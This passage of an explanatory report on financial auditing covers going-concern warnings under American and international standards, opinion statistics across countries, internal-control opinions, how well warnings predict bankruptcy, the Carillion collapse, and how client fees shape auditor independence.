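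If there is a material uncertainty, the heading becomes "Material Uncertainty Related to Going Concern". As in the United States, the opinion stays clean if the notes disclose the problem adequately, and is qualified or adverse if they do not. If managers had no realistic alternative to closing the company but still prepared its accounts on a going-concern basis, the auditor must give an adverse opinion, even if the notes state that the assumption is wrong.

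The IAASB also requires the assessment to cover a longer period. The PCAOB's period is at most one year from the date of the accounts, while the IAASB's is at least twelve months from the date the company approves them. Suppose Harrow approves its accounts on March 1 and must repay its credit line on January 31 of the following year, when it will have borrowed $21.5 million. The assessment would cover that repayment under the IAASB's standard but could stop a month earlier under the PCAOB's. American accounting rules would also require Harrow's managers to consider the repayment, and Mosco and Crowley report that the FASB expected auditors to mention a doubt whenever managers disclosed one.

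If managers refuse to assess the company's prospects for the next twelve months, the auditor may treat this as a scope limitation, which can lead to a disclaimer of opinion. Auditors must evaluate managers' assessment even when there are no warning signs, and must not favour evidence that supports it. If a rescue depends on an outside backer, the auditor needs evidence that the backer is both willing and able to pay.

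For listed companies, the auditor must also report "close calls", in which managers needed significant judgment to conclude that there was no material uncertainty. The IAASB's *Reporting Going Concern Matters in the Auditor's Report* (2025) gives the example of a company that has lost customers and begun a turnaround that shows some signs of working. The auditor must refer to any related note and explain how it evaluated managers' assessment. For Harrow, the auditor might describe how it confirmed the credit line and tested the forecast against higher spending. An auditor following PCAOB standards could leave the subject out of its report if it was satisfied with the credit line, unless the decision was difficult enough to count as a critical audit matter.

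The auditor should generally not be the first to publish facts about the company. If readers need more information, the auditor can encourage managers to disclose it. The IAASB expects some managers to improve their notes because they know the auditor will discuss the issue.

Close calls may be easy to miss, however, because they appear under the same "Going Concern" heading as the routine statement for a healthy company. ICAEW, which represents chartered accountants in England and Wales, objected in *Proposed revisions to ISA (UK) 240 and ISA (UK) 570* (2026) that the shared heading does not make close calls prominent enough. The IAASB's staff suggest an optional subtitle, "No Material Uncertainty Related to Going Concern", but that would make a close call look even more like good news. ICAEW still preferred to keep British rules in line with the international ones, and the FRC (2026), the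 British audit regulator, adopted a matching standard in April 2026.

### The PCAOB's stalled revision

In the United States, investors and auditors disagree about how to improve these warnings. At a PCAOB advisory meeting in 2023, which Ho describes, auditors' representatives wanted the board to adopt the FASB's definition of substantial doubt. Managers and auditors would then apply the same test, but the threshold would probably be higher and warnings fewer. Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant of the SEC, argued for warnings that begin early and grow stronger as a company's position worsens. Another investor representative wanted to drop the twelve-month limit, since companies already disclose payments due several years ahead. Brian Croteau of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers replied that companies' other disclosures about risks and cash already give investors more timely information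 than an audit report can.

PCAOB staff were planning a consultation on the standard in January 2015, according to the Journal of Accountancy, and in September 2023 Ho expected a proposal within months. None had appeared by May 2026, when the board's new leaders dropped almost every pending project. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026) lists research on technology as the only item kept from the previous year's agenda. The board then asked the public what it should work on. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit firms' association, named going concern among its priorities in its *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Standard Setting* (2026).

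By late November 2026 the PCAOB had put going concern back on its agenda. Its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* describes "targeted amendments" to coordinate auditors' duties with managers' and respond to investors' changing needs. The amendments might also partly align the PCAOB's standard with the new international one. Staff are still evaluating comments and drafting a project plan, and the board has set no date for a proposal.

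## How often auditors issue negative opinions

Companies that file accounts with the SEC often get a going-concern paragraph but almost never a modified opinion. Ideagen's *Going concern opinions* covers more than 6,700 annual reports for fiscal 2025. Auditors added the paragraph to 19.6 percent of them, or roughly 1,300 companies' reports. Ideagen is a software firm that owns Audit Analytics, a database that has tracked American audit reports for two decades.

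### Twenty years of going-concern paragraphs

Going-concern opinions peaked in fiscal 2008, during the financial crisis, when 2,853 companies received one, or 28.3 percent of those that filed. The share fell to 18.5 percent by fiscal 2020, then rose to 24.3 percent in fiscal 2022, according to Audit Analytics' *Going Concerns* (2023).

Special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), a great many of which went public in 2020 and 2021, increased the 2022 figure. A SPAC is a shell that raises money to buy a business it has not yet chosen, and it usually has to return the money if it finds none by a deadline. Many SPACs are therefore within a year of closing even when nothing has gone wrong. Auditors gave a going-concern paragraph to 540 of the 572 SPACs that filed for fiscal 2022. Without SPACs, the rate would have been between 18 and 19 percent.

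The counts also change after publication. The Trusted Professional's *Number of Going Concern Opinions Decreased by 31% Since 2004* gives 1,515 companies for 2023 and 1,896 for 2022. The 2022 count is 80 higher than in Audit Analytics' earlier review. Some companies file late, which may explain the difference.

### Why the average misleads

The SEC sorts companies largely by the value of the shares that the public holds. "Large accelerated filers" have at least $700 million of such shares. "Non-accelerated filers" have less than $75 million, or less than $700 million combined with annual revenue under $100 million. Audit Analytics counted these going-concern paragraphs for fiscal 2022:

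| Type of company | Annual reports | With a going-concern paragraph | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-accelerated filers | 4,100 | 1,752 | 42.7% |
| Accelerated filers | 905 | 46 | 5.1% |
| Large accelerated filers | 2,472 | 18 | 0.7% |

The smallest companies filed 55 percent of the reports and received 96 percent of the going-concern paragraphs. By fiscal 2025 the rates had fallen to 36 percent for small companies and 0.3 percent for the largest, but the gap had not narrowed. Hardly any company has the average one-in-five chance of a warning.

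The overall rate of going-concern warnings can also change when auditors' judgments and companies' financial health stay the same. At 2025 rates, auditors in a stock market with 1,000 small and 1,000 large companies would warn about 363 of them, or 18 percent. If 400 typical small companies then left the market, the rate would drop to 14 percent.

More than 70 percent of the going-concern warnings for fiscal 2025 went to companies that had received one the year before. According to Audit Analytics' figures, of the 1,714 companies warned in fiscal 2021, 1,123 were warned again a year later, 484 filed no annual report, and only 107 received an audit report without the warning.

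The end of the SPAC boom probably increased the number that stopped filing, but the pattern is older. In an earlier edition of Audit Analytics' review *Going Concerns*, 561 companies received a going-concern paragraph in 2018 but not in 2019. Of these, 148 got a clean opinion and 413 filed no audit opinion. The number of warnings may therefore fall because troubled companies have stopped filing rather than because they have recovered.

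Few auditors explain a going-concern warning at length. Of the 8,044 American reports with a going-concern paragraph from 2020 to 2024, only 6.5 percent also discussed the company's survival as a critical audit matter, according to Ideagen's *The mystery of the missing going concern critical audit matters*. Auditors may think the paragraph already covers the subject. In fiscal 2024, auditors wrote 50 critical audit matters about survival in reports that had no going-concern paragraph. These are the nearest American equivalent to the "close calls" that auditors of listed companies will have to report under the new international standard.

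### Canada and Australia

Rates in Canada and Australia are higher still. In fiscal 2024, auditors issued going-concern opinions on 2,189 companies registered with SEDAR, Canada's national securities filing system, 62 percent of the total. But the rate was only 13 percent for companies with their main listing on the Toronto Stock Exchange, as Ideagen's *SEDAR and Canadian exchanges going concern opinions* shows.

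The difference comes mostly from what the companies do. Mining companies make up 20 percent of Toronto's listings but 44 percent of those on the TSX Venture Exchange, which caters to young companies. A company exploring for copper may spend money for ten years before it produces any copper to sell, and it survives by selling more shares. Its auditor can truthfully write the same warning every year, and 81 percent of Canadian going-concern paragraphs are repeats.

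Australia also has many small miners. Black's *More firms risk failing than during COVID era* cites a study by the accountants' body Chartered Accountants ANZ. In 2025, auditors gave going-concern warnings to almost half of listed mining companies and 28 percent of other listed companies, up from almost a third and a fifth in 2021.

International standards require auditors to look further ahead than American standards do, which could add some warnings in both countries. But this difference can't explain much of Canada's 62 percent, because Canadian auditors generally apply the same standards to companies listed in Toronto.

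### Modified opinions in the United States and China

Published counts of modified opinions in SEC filings are hard to find. The number must be close to zero, because SEC staff treat nearly all such filings as deficient. A 2016 article listed in Audit Analytics' blog archive, *Audit Opinions*, is titled "Disclaimer of Opinion – have you ever seen one?" That year, the drug company Valeant was late with its accounts, and anything short of a clean opinion could have meant a default on large loans. Lenders as well as the SEC can therefore make a modified opinion very expensive.

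China's securities regulator lets companies publish accounts with qualified opinions and disclaimers, and it counts them. By April 30, 2026, 5,517 listed companies had published their 2025 accounts. The China Securities Regulatory Commission, in *上市公司 2025 年年度财务报告会计监管报告*, its annual review of listed companies' accounts, gives these figures:

| Opinion on the 2025 accounts | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
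| Clean, with no added paragraph | 5,303 | 96.1% |
| Clean, with a going-concern paragraph or another paragraph drawing attention to a problem | 109 | 2.0% |
| Qualified | 87 | 1.6% |
| Disclaimer | 18 | 0.3% |

No company received an adverse opinion, since the first three rows and the last add up to the total. Chinese regulators class everything except the first row as "non-standard". Auditors issued 214 non-standard opinions for 2025, up from 192 among 5,413 companies the year before, according to GMT8 Press' *192 A-share companies' annual reports are labeled as "non-standard"*.

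Negative opinions come out late in the reporting season. *七家非标年报剖析* (Dong 2026), an article in the China Securities Journal, counted 1,285 reports published by the evening of April 7. Only seven had non-standard opinions, and all seven were clean opinions with an added paragraph. The 105 qualified opinions and disclaimers therefore all appeared in the last three weeks or so of April. The delay may come from auditors chasing missing evidence or from managers arguing. A count on April 7 would have put the non-standard rate at 0.5 percent instead of 3.9 percent.

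Some of these opinions are very informative. The Chinese Institute of Certified Public Accountants collects the auditors' reasons, and its list of disclaimers, *出具无法表示意见的财务报表审计报告情况*, includes the one on Ruimaotong, a supply-chain company. Customers owed Ruimaotong 9.7 billion yuan, and the auditor could not establish how much of it they would pay. The company also had 10.4 billion yuan, almost half its assets, invested in other businesses, and the auditor could not get the financial records of the important ones. Creditors were suing for 6 billion yuan, and managers had set aside 4.4 million yuan to cover the claims.

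CICPA's *出具保留意见的财务报表审计报告情况*, a list of qualified opinions, includes a milder case. On April 28, 2026, a regional office of the securities regulator issued a warning to Kangxin New Materials for inflating its revenue and profit between 2016 and 2021. Kangxin could not say how large the effects were, so its auditor could not tell whether they had distorted the 2025 accounts. The auditor therefore issued a qualified opinion.

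If Ruimaotong or Kangxin filed its annual reports with the SEC instead, investors might never see the list of what its auditor could not verify.

Fewer than 2 percent of Chinese listed companies received a modified opinion, even though their regulator accepts such opinions, so the SEC's refusal to accept them can't be the only reason they are rare. The absence of adverse opinions fits the idea that companies usually correct a figure when an auditor says it is wrong, whereas missing evidence is harder to put right. The totals also fit a less flattering explanation, that auditors find it easier to tell a client that evidence is missing than that its accounts are false.

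### Adverse opinions on internal controls

American auditors do give large companies one explicitly negative opinion that the SEC accepts, the adverse opinion on internal controls. Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts right, such as having one employee approve a payment and another record it. Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers to assess these controls every year, and Section 404(b) requires the company's auditor to report on them too.

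An auditor gives an adverse opinion if it finds a "material weakness", a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error will go undetected. Suppose a bookkeeper at Northfield Tools, the fictional manufacturer, can add a new supplier to the system and pay it without anyone else's approval. The auditor may decide that this is a material weakness even if the bookkeeper is honest and every figure in the accounts is correct.

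The requirement for an auditor's opinion has applied since 2004 to companies with at least $75 million of publicly held shares, but Congress and the SEC have added exemptions. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes two of them. Companies with less than $100 million of revenue are exempt unless their publicly held shares are worth $700 million or more. "Emerging growth companies", which have revenue below $1.235 billion and meet other conditions, are exempt for up to five years.

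In the first year, fiscal 2004, auditors gave adverse opinions on controls to 450 companies, or 15.8 percent of those they examined. Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2023) shows that the rate fell to 3.5 percent in fiscal 2010, then rose unevenly to 7.6 percent, or 257 companies, in fiscal 2022, the last year in the series. That year, auditors cited problems with information technology in 54.5 percent of adverse opinions and a shortage of trained accounting staff in 53.7 percent.

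Companies probably improved their controls after 2004. More than four fifths of those that dropped off the adverse list in 2005 and 2006 did so by reporting effective controls, while the rest filed no new assessment. But in 2007 the PCAOB replaced its standard for these audits with one that cut procedures it considered unnecessary, and auditors may find fewer problems when they test less. The mix of companies also changed. The adverse rate fell from 6.8 percent in fiscal 2019 to 4.7 percent in fiscal 2020, just after the SEC had exempted many low-revenue companies, and the number of opinions fell by about 400.

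Audit firms hardly ever modify an opinion on a large company's accounts, yet in 2022 the same firms, paid by the same clients, told 257 companies that their controls did not work. One reason must be that an adverse control opinion does not make the annual report deficient. Another is that the opinion describes the controls as they stood on the last day of the financial year. If Northfield's auditor objects to an inventory figure in February, managers can still correct it before they publish the accounts, but they can't go back and install a control that was missing on December 31.

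In fiscal 2022, managers reported ineffective controls at 39.9 percent of the companies where they assessed controls without an auditor's opinion. These companies are mostly small, and many can't afford enough accountants to divide the work safely, so the figure is not directly comparable with the auditors' 7.6 percent. Still, it suggests that many companies will publish unfavourable findings about themselves if they can bear the consequences.

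### Whether the control warning comes in time

A control opinion is most useful if it warns investors before they learn that the accounts were wrong. A company that finds a material error in its published accounts must restate them, which means issuing corrected figures. The GAO describes a 2023 study of companies that restated, in which auditors had given 34 percent an adverse control opinion while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The other 66 percent had favourable control opinions, which their auditors revised only after the problem became public. Rice and Weber found in 2012 that few companies had reported a control weakness before they restated.

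Similarly, in a 2017 study that the GAO also cites, auditors had reported material weaknesses before the fraud came to light in only 36 of 127 cases.

Managers cited ineffective controls in 93 of the 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023 that the GAO looked at, though the sample was too small to represent all companies. The high share partly reflects hindsight, because a serious error in published accounts is itself strong evidence that the controls failed, and an auditor who saw the same controls a year earlier had less evidence.

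Studies that start from restatements also leave out cases where an auditor reported a weakness and the company fixed it before anything went wrong. The 34 percent figure therefore measures how often a warning preceded a known failure. It does not show how many failures the warnings prevented, or how often auditors gave warnings that no restatement followed. According to the GAO, the Center for Audit Quality found in 2024 that reports of ineffective controls do not predict restatements.

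The SEC now wants to require far fewer of these opinions. Its *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal published in May, would keep the requirement only for the largest companies and raise the threshold for that group from $700 million of publicly held shares to $2 billion. *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, cites the SEC's estimate that 26.7 percent of all registered companies would be newly exempt.

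The best evidence for the proposal is a study, cited by the SEC, that compared companies newly exempted in 2020 with those that still needed an auditor's opinion on their controls. It found no significant difference in the weaknesses that managers disclosed or in the quality of the accounts. However, the exemption covered companies with less than $100 million of revenue, and many companies in the new proposal are much bigger. The SEC argues that the bigger companies need the opinion less, because analysts and large investors watch them more closely and they already tend to have better controls. It also concedes that losing the opinion could lead to weaker controls and less reliable accounts at some companies.

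Exempting these companies would save them money. In a GAO sample of 98 companies, audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year a company lost its exemption.

### Errors corrected before publication

These counts exclude errors that a company corrects before it publishes its accounts. They also exclude errors left in the accounts because managers refused to make a correction, called an adjustment, and the auditor waived it, usually because the auditor considered the amount immaterial. Arthur Andersen waived adjustments at Enron in this way.

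Accountants generally believe that the threat of a bad opinion works. *What's in an Auditor's Report*, a chapter of the popular handbook *Accounting For Dummies*, states that the prospect of an adverse opinion "almost always motivates a business to give way". This is a practitioner's impression. To measure the effect, a researcher would need the auditors' private working papers, with a list of every adjustment they proposed and its outcome.

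Adverse control opinions partly reveal this hidden work. When an auditor finds a company's controls ineffective but its accounts fair, it has concluded that the weakness left no material error in the final figures. Sometimes there was never an error, but in other cases the auditor found one that the company's staff had missed, and managers corrected it before the accounts were final.

The number of negative opinions can be the same whether auditors are very effective or nearly useless. Suppose that in each of two countries, 50 out of 1,000 companies draft accounts with a material error, and managers correct every error their auditors raise. In the first country, auditors get 45 of the errors corrected, so five sets of published accounts are wrong. In the second, auditors get only five corrected, because they miss the others or keep quiet about them, so 45 sets are wrong. Both countries publish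 1,000 clean opinions, and distinguishing them requires evidence from outside the audit reports.

Restatements provide some of that evidence. For each year from 2014 to 2016, an average of 1.5 percent of the largest companies later restated their accounts to correct a material error, as did 2.7 percent of mid-sized companies and 4 percent of emerging growth companies, according to SEC figures in the GAO's report. Nearly all of those accounts must have had clean opinions. Any undiscovered errors would make the true error rate higher. But some restatements reflect well on auditors, who sometimes discover an old error during a later audit.

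Regulators can also check accounts themselves. In 2024 ASIC, the Australian companies regulator, reported on its review of 188 financial reports, chosen because they seemed more likely to contain errors or poor disclosure. It raised problems with 25 of them, and the companies made adjustments totalling A$1.886 billion. ASIC also examined the auditors' files for 15 audits and found shortcomings in 12. Because ASIC chose risky cases, these proportions are higher than they would be for Australian companies in general. The review still found some large errors that had got past both managers and auditors.

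## How well going-concern warnings predict bankruptcy

Auditors can miss a failure, by not warning about a company that then fails, or raise a false alarm, by warning about a company that survives. Researchers usually measure both errors by checking whether the company filed for bankruptcy within a year of its audit report. By that test, American auditors miss nearly half of bankruptcies, and about four fifths of the companies they warn about do not go bankrupt.

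### Why both errors can be large at once

Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 companies will fail in the coming year. Auditors warn about 60 of them, and about 5 percent of the others:

| | Failed | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 60 | 495 | 555 |
| No warning | 40 | 9,405 | 9,445 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The auditors missed 40 percent of the failures, and 89 percent of their warnings were false alarms. Yet they gave no warning to 95 percent of the survivors, and a company with a warning was about 25 times as likely to fail as one without. Most warnings were false alarms because 99 companies survived for every one that failed, so even a 5 percent error rate among survivors produced more warnings than the failures did.

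Auditors could miss fewer failures by warning at a lower level of doubt, but they would raise more false alarms. If they warned about 80 of the 100 failing companies and 15 percent of the survivors, 95 percent of their warnings would be false alarms. To reduce both kinds of error, they would need better information or better judgment.

### Error rates in the United States and Britain

*Do forecasts of bankruptcy cause bankruptcy?* (Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) uses 20,773 annual observations of American companies from 2000 to 2014. Auditors gave 1,535 going-concern warnings, and 522 companies filed for bankruptcy within a year of the audit report. Auditors had warned about only 282 of those, so they missed 46 percent of the bankruptcies. Of the companies that received a warning, 82 percent did not file within the year.

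The warnings were still very informative. About 18 percent of companies that received one went bankrupt, compared with 1.2 percent of those that didn't. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the warnings because so few companies went bankrupt. Auditors were right about 93 percent of the time, but predicting that no company would go bankrupt would have been right 97.5 percent of the time.

In *Are going concern issues disclosed in audit reports...*, Desai and colleagues (2020) looked only at companies receiving their first warning, which excludes the many repeat warnings. Of 2,921 such companies between 1999 and 2015, 16.8 percent entered bankruptcy within a year.

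These low percentages are hard to reconcile with the idea that auditors warn only when they put the chance of failure above 50 percent. Perhaps auditors overestimate the danger or use a lower threshold. Bankruptcy within a year is also a narrow definition of failure. A company may close without going to court, sell itself cheaply to a rival, or file for bankruptcy in the fourteenth month. The many companies that stop publishing accounts after a warning are probably struggling too. Other companies survive because the warning frightens managers into raising money, and researchers then count a useful warning as a false alarm.

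After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators and journalists complained that auditors had failed to warn of many bankruptcies. Geiger, Raghunandan and Riccardi (2014), in *The Global Financial Crisis*, studied financially stressed companies that went bankrupt between 2004 and 2010. They found that auditors were significantly more likely to warn before a bankruptcy once the crisis began, after controlling for other factors that affect warnings. This is evidence against the claim that auditors became more lenient during the crisis, though they may have found it easier to doubt a company's survival when banks were also failing.

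The most prominent recent figures are British and less favourable to auditors. In *Reward for failure* (2024), Brackley, Jabbour and colleagues examined the 250 largest listed companies that collapsed between 2010 and 2022. Three in four had received no going-concern warning the year before they collapsed, according to the study's publisher, the University of Sheffield's Audit Reform Lab. Among the largest audit firms, EY had issued warnings for 20 percent of its collapsed clients, PwC for 23 percent and Deloitte for 36 percent.

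ICAEW, the accountants' body, replied that the study gave too little weight to company directors and to the government's decision to halt audit reforms. That criticism concerns who shares the blame and does not change the count. A better objection is that a study of collapses alone cannot measure false alarms, so an auditor who warned every client would get a perfect score. The British rate is also not directly comparable with the American 46 percent, because the British study covers only the largest collapses and is not limited to American-style bankruptcy filings.

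### Auditors against statistical models

Researchers can check whether auditors could predict bankruptcy better by comparing their warnings with a statistical model. They build the model from figures such as debt, cash and losses at thousands of past companies, finding the combination that best separates those that failed from those that survived. They then use it to estimate the risk of failure at other companies.

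Studies of failures in the 1970s and 1980s mostly found that such models identified failing companies more often than auditors did. But some of these studies used equal numbers of failed and surviving companies, which makes false alarms look rare. With 100 of each, the auditors in the table above would give 60 correct warnings and only 5 false alarms.

In *Do going concern opinions provide incremental information to predict corporate defaults?*, Gutierrez, Krupa and colleagues (2020) used data from 1996 to 2015 and found that auditors' warnings alone predicted defaults about as well as a model that included financial ratios. This is a little disappointing, since auditors can read loan contracts and board minutes, while anyone with the published accounts can calculate the ratios. But an auditor can only warn or not warn, while a model can give each company its own probability.

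Auditors and models also pick out somewhat different companies. When Gutierrez and colleagues added the warnings to a model that already used financial ratios and market data, it identified 4.4 percent more defaults without raising more false alarms. Auditors therefore have some information that is not in share prices or accounts, but it improves default predictions only slightly.

Some bankruptcies are hard to predict. PwC issued no going-concern warning in its 2014 audit of the electronics retailer RadioShack, which later went bankrupt. In one version of their analysis, Papakostas and colleagues estimated from public data that RadioShack's risk of bankruptcy without a warning was about 0.2 percent, so an auditor relying on their model would not have issued a warning either.

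### Whether a warning causes the failure it predicts

Managers often plead with auditors that a warning will bankrupt the company, and it can. Suppose that Harrow Instruments, the fictional equipment maker with a $25 million credit line, has a contract that lets the bank withdraw the credit if Harrow's auditor adds a going-concern paragraph. Harrow can survive the year with the credit line but not without it, so the paragraph could cause the bankruptcy it warns about. A warning may also lead lenders to raise interest rates and customers to move to a competitor that seems more likely to honour its guarantees.

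In *Prediction versus Inducement and the Informational Efficiency of Going Concern Opinions*, Gerakos, Hahn and colleagues (2016) call the two possibilities prediction and inducement. Three of these four researchers also worked on the study by Papakostas and colleagues, which tries to distinguish prediction from inducement.

Auditors have private information, which makes it hard to tell whether their warnings cause companies to fail. Suppose 100 companies have published accounts that look just like Harrow's, but at 10 of them the bank has privately told managers that it will not renew their loan. Auditors find out and warn about those 10, and 8 fail. Of the other 90, 9 fail. The failure rate is eight times as high among companies with a warning, even if the warnings did no harm.

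Researchers cannot settle the matter by experiment, because they cannot assign going-concern warnings at random. They also cannot adjust for the private information, because they never see it. They could instead use something that affects the auditor's readiness to warn but is not otherwise connected with bankruptcy, such as how strict the auditor's local office is. Papakostas and colleagues doubt that anything suitable exists, because companies choose their auditors, and a struggling company may seek out a lenient one.

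They therefore asked how large the effect would be under different assumptions about what auditors know. For a company with public data *x* and private information *u*, their model has three parts:

- chance of a warning = Φ(g(x) + u)
- chance of bankruptcy with a warning = Φ(b₁(x) + u)
- chance of bankruptcy without a warning = Φ(b₀(x) + u)

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any score into a probability. Bad private news raises *u*, which raises all three probabilities. To find the effect of a warning, the researchers average the second and third probabilities over all possible values of *u*, then divide one average by the other.

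The data show how often similar companies receive a warning, go bankrupt, or both. To solve for g, b₁ and b₀, the researchers must assume how widely *u* varies, because they cannot estimate this from the data. Suppose a company's risk of bankruptcy would be 5 percent if the auditor knew only the public figures. A typical piece of bad private news raises that risk to 6 percent if *u* has a standard deviation of 0.1, and to 26 percent if the standard deviation is 1.

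The estimated effect depends enormously on this assumption:

| Assumed private information (standard deviation) | Average ratio of bankruptcy risk with a warning to risk without | Average added risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Very little (0.1) | 111 | 10.0 |
| Moderate (0.5) | 34 | 4.1 |
| A lot, mostly good news (0.88) | 28 | 2.8 |
| A lot, good and bad equally (1.0) | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| A lot, mostly bad news (1.05) | 1.5 | 0.3 |

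The very large ratios come largely from healthy companies, whose risk was tiny to begin with. With moderate private information, a warning would have raised Apple's estimated risk in 2001 from 0.1 percent to 2.4 percent. For the theme park operator Six Flags, which received a warning in 2009 and went bankrupt, the estimate rises only from 3.7 to 5.2 percent. The added risk in the last column is therefore easier to interpret than the ratio. It is the estimated chance that a warning would bankrupt a company that would otherwise have survived.

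Papakostas and colleagues conclude that warnings probably cause some bankruptcies. But their model assumes that a warning never makes bankruptcy less likely, so they could not have found that warnings save companies on balance. This assumption is not as uncontroversial as they say, because a warning can push directors to cut spending or lenders to renegotiate. When they tried a standard model without this assumption, the estimates implied that warnings made bankruptcy less likely for some companies, which they considered unreasonable.

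The more auditors learn in private, especially bad news, the more believable the lower estimates seem. But if auditors know so much, it is odd that their warnings add so little to a good statistical model. Plausible estimates of the average effect run from a fraction of a percentage point to several points.

Another study, *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy*, found that companies with a warning went bankrupt more often than distressed companies without one, and treated the gap as evidence that the warnings helped cause bankruptcies. Auditors' private information about the companies could produce the same gap. The gap grew around the time of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act but not during the 2008 crisis, which is hard to explain by general economic conditions alone.

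The belief that a warning can help cause a client's failure may matter even if the effect is small. *Going-concern judgments* describes a laboratory experiment in which, when a warning could bring about the failure, people playing auditors gave fewer warnings and those playing clients changed auditors more often. An auditor who wants to spare a client can also justify withholding a warning as a way to save jobs.

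### How investors react

*Investor Reaction to Going Concern Audit Reports* (Menon and Williams, 2010) found that share prices fall relative to the wider market when companies disclose a going-concern warning. The fall was steeper when the auditor cited trouble obtaining finance, which suggests that investors learned something new. It was also steeper when the warning itself broke the terms of a loan. This is some of the most direct evidence for inducement, because the auditor's report then changes the company's position with its lender.

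The reaction seems to come from large professional investors. Menon and Williams found no detectable fall at companies where such investors held few shares, and these investors reduced their holdings after a warning. Small shareholders may overlook the warning or not understand it.

Many investors anticipate a going-concern warning. According to *Does the market know?*, shares in companies about to receive one did 9.98 percent worse over the preceding 30 days than shares in similar distressed companies, and short sellers, who profit when a price falls, increased their bets. The fall in the share price on the day of disclosure therefore excludes what investors had already guessed, and it may include their reaction to bad results that the company publishes at the same time.

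Investors also take the absence of a going-concern warning as reassurance, though the PCAOB advises them not to. Earlier research cited in *Information Transfer of Bankruptcy Announcements* found that a bankrupt company's shares fall further if its auditor gave no warning. The paper itself found that rival companies' shares also fall further in these cases. This may be because a bankruptcy without a warning makes investors doubt the clean audit reports of similar companies.

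### Carillion

Carillion, a British construction company that also ran public services, published its 2016 accounts on March 1, 2017. KPMG gave them a clean opinion without a going-concern warning. Carillion then paid a record dividend of £79 million, according to the British Parliament's Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy and Work and Pensions Committees (2018). In July the company cut the value of its contracts by £845 million, and by September the total reduction was £1,045 million, as much as its profits for the previous seven years combined. Carillion went into liquidation in January 2018 with almost £7 billion of liabilities and £29 million in cash.

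*It should be all over for the Big 4* (Tax Research UK, 2018) quotes the committees' report as saying that KPMG had audited Carillion for 19 years, earned £29 million and never qualified its opinion. The committees thought that questionable assumptions about contract revenue should have alerted KPMG. But their chairs acknowledged, in a letter quoted by Construction Enquirer, that KPMG's report on the 2016 accounts mentioned the uncertainty in revenue estimates. According to *KPMG defends role in Carillion audit*, Peter Meehan, the partner who signed the report, told MPs that he had challenged managers about low margins, debt and pensions. He denied that they had misled him.

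The Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial markets regulator, found in *Carillion plc (in liquidation)* (2026) that Carillion's announcements, including its 2016 results, were misleading and reckless, and did not reflect signs of losses on major contracts. An auditor who accepts inflated contract values will also underestimate the risk of failure, because any cash forecast is based on those contracts.

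Auditors commonly answer such cases by saying that no one asks them to forecast, and they are right about the rules. In *Auditing Going Concern Uncertainty*, a review of 172 studies, Geiger, Gold and Wallage (2021) point out that auditing standards have never required auditors to predict whether a client will survive. For that reason, the review does not consider a missed failure or a false alarm an error by the auditor, although researchers call both errors.

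The reply is weaker when the auditor did not properly examine the risk of bankruptcy. According to Ciferi, an auditing website, the FRC called KPMG's going-concern work on Carillion's 2016 accounts "seriously deficient" and fined the firm a record £21 million. That criticism would hold even if Carillion had found a rescuer.

### Protection from lawsuits

Auditors also have a financial reason to warn. Geiger, Gold and Wallage cite research from 1994 to support the view that an auditor who gives no warning before a company fails often faces substantial costs from lawsuits and a damaged reputation. A warning should help in court, because investors who read that a company might not survive will struggle to argue that the auditor hid the danger.

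It is hard to measure how much a warning protects the auditor from lawsuits. Auditors are probably most willing to warn when they expect a lawsuit, so the companies that receive warnings may be those whose investors were already most likely to sue. If so, comparing lawsuit rates for companies with and without warnings would understate the protection. The auditor must also weigh the more immediate risk of losing the client, since clients that survive after a warning are significantly more likely to change auditors.

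## Whether client fees and the threat of dismissal suppress negative opinions

A client that dislikes its audit report can hire another auditor for the following year, while a lawsuit over a missing warning may take years to be filed. Economists mostly treat the auditor's response to this pressure as a calculation, while psychologists mostly treat it as a bias the auditor does not notice. Since 2001, researchers have been able to test both ideas using the fees that American companies report paying their auditors.

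### What an auditor stands to lose

The accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo set out the standard economic theory in 1981. DeAngelo defined the quality of an audit as the probability that the auditor both discovers a problem in the client's accounts and reports it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, list this as one of the two most cited definitions. It multiplies two chances:

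audit quality = chance of finding a problem × chance of reporting it once found

An auditor that finds 80 percent of serious errors and reports 90 percent of those it finds will report 72 percent of all serious errors. An auditor that finds 95 percent but reports only half of those will report 47.5 percent, even though it is better at finding errors.

Client fees put pressure on an auditor mainly through the profits it expects from later audits. A new auditor has to spend a lot of time learning a client's business, and a client that changes auditors has to go through this process again. An established auditor can therefore charge more than its work costs without much fear that a rival will undercut it. In DeAngelo's theory, these future profits give the auditor a stake in keeping the client. Some auditors discount their initial fees to win this future business, which accountants call low-balling.

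DeAngelo argued that large audit firms are more independent because they rely less on any single client. A large firm also has more to lose if it covers up for one client, because the others may leave when they find out.

A simple inequality captures the auditor's choice. An auditor that has found a serious error has a financial reason to report it if

p × L > d × F

- p is the chance that the error later comes out and the auditor takes the blame
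- L is what the auditor would then lose in damages, fines and other clients
- d is how much reporting the error adds to the chance that the client leaves
- F is the future profit the auditor expects from the client

Suppose an auditor has found an error at Northfield Tools, the fictional manufacturer, and another at a much smaller company. It expects to keep each client for ten years, earning $200,000 a year from Northfield and $20,000 from the small company after costs. The other figures are invented too, and the sums ignore interest:

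| | Small client | Northfield |
|---|---|---|
| Future profit from the client (F) | $200,000 | $2 million |
| Added chance that the client leaves (d) | 40% | 40% |
| Expected loss from reporting (d × F) | $80,000 | $800,000 |
| Chance that the auditor takes the blame later (p) | 4% | 10% |
| Loss if it does (L) | $1 million | $20 million |
| Expected loss from silence (p × L) | $40,000 | $2 million |

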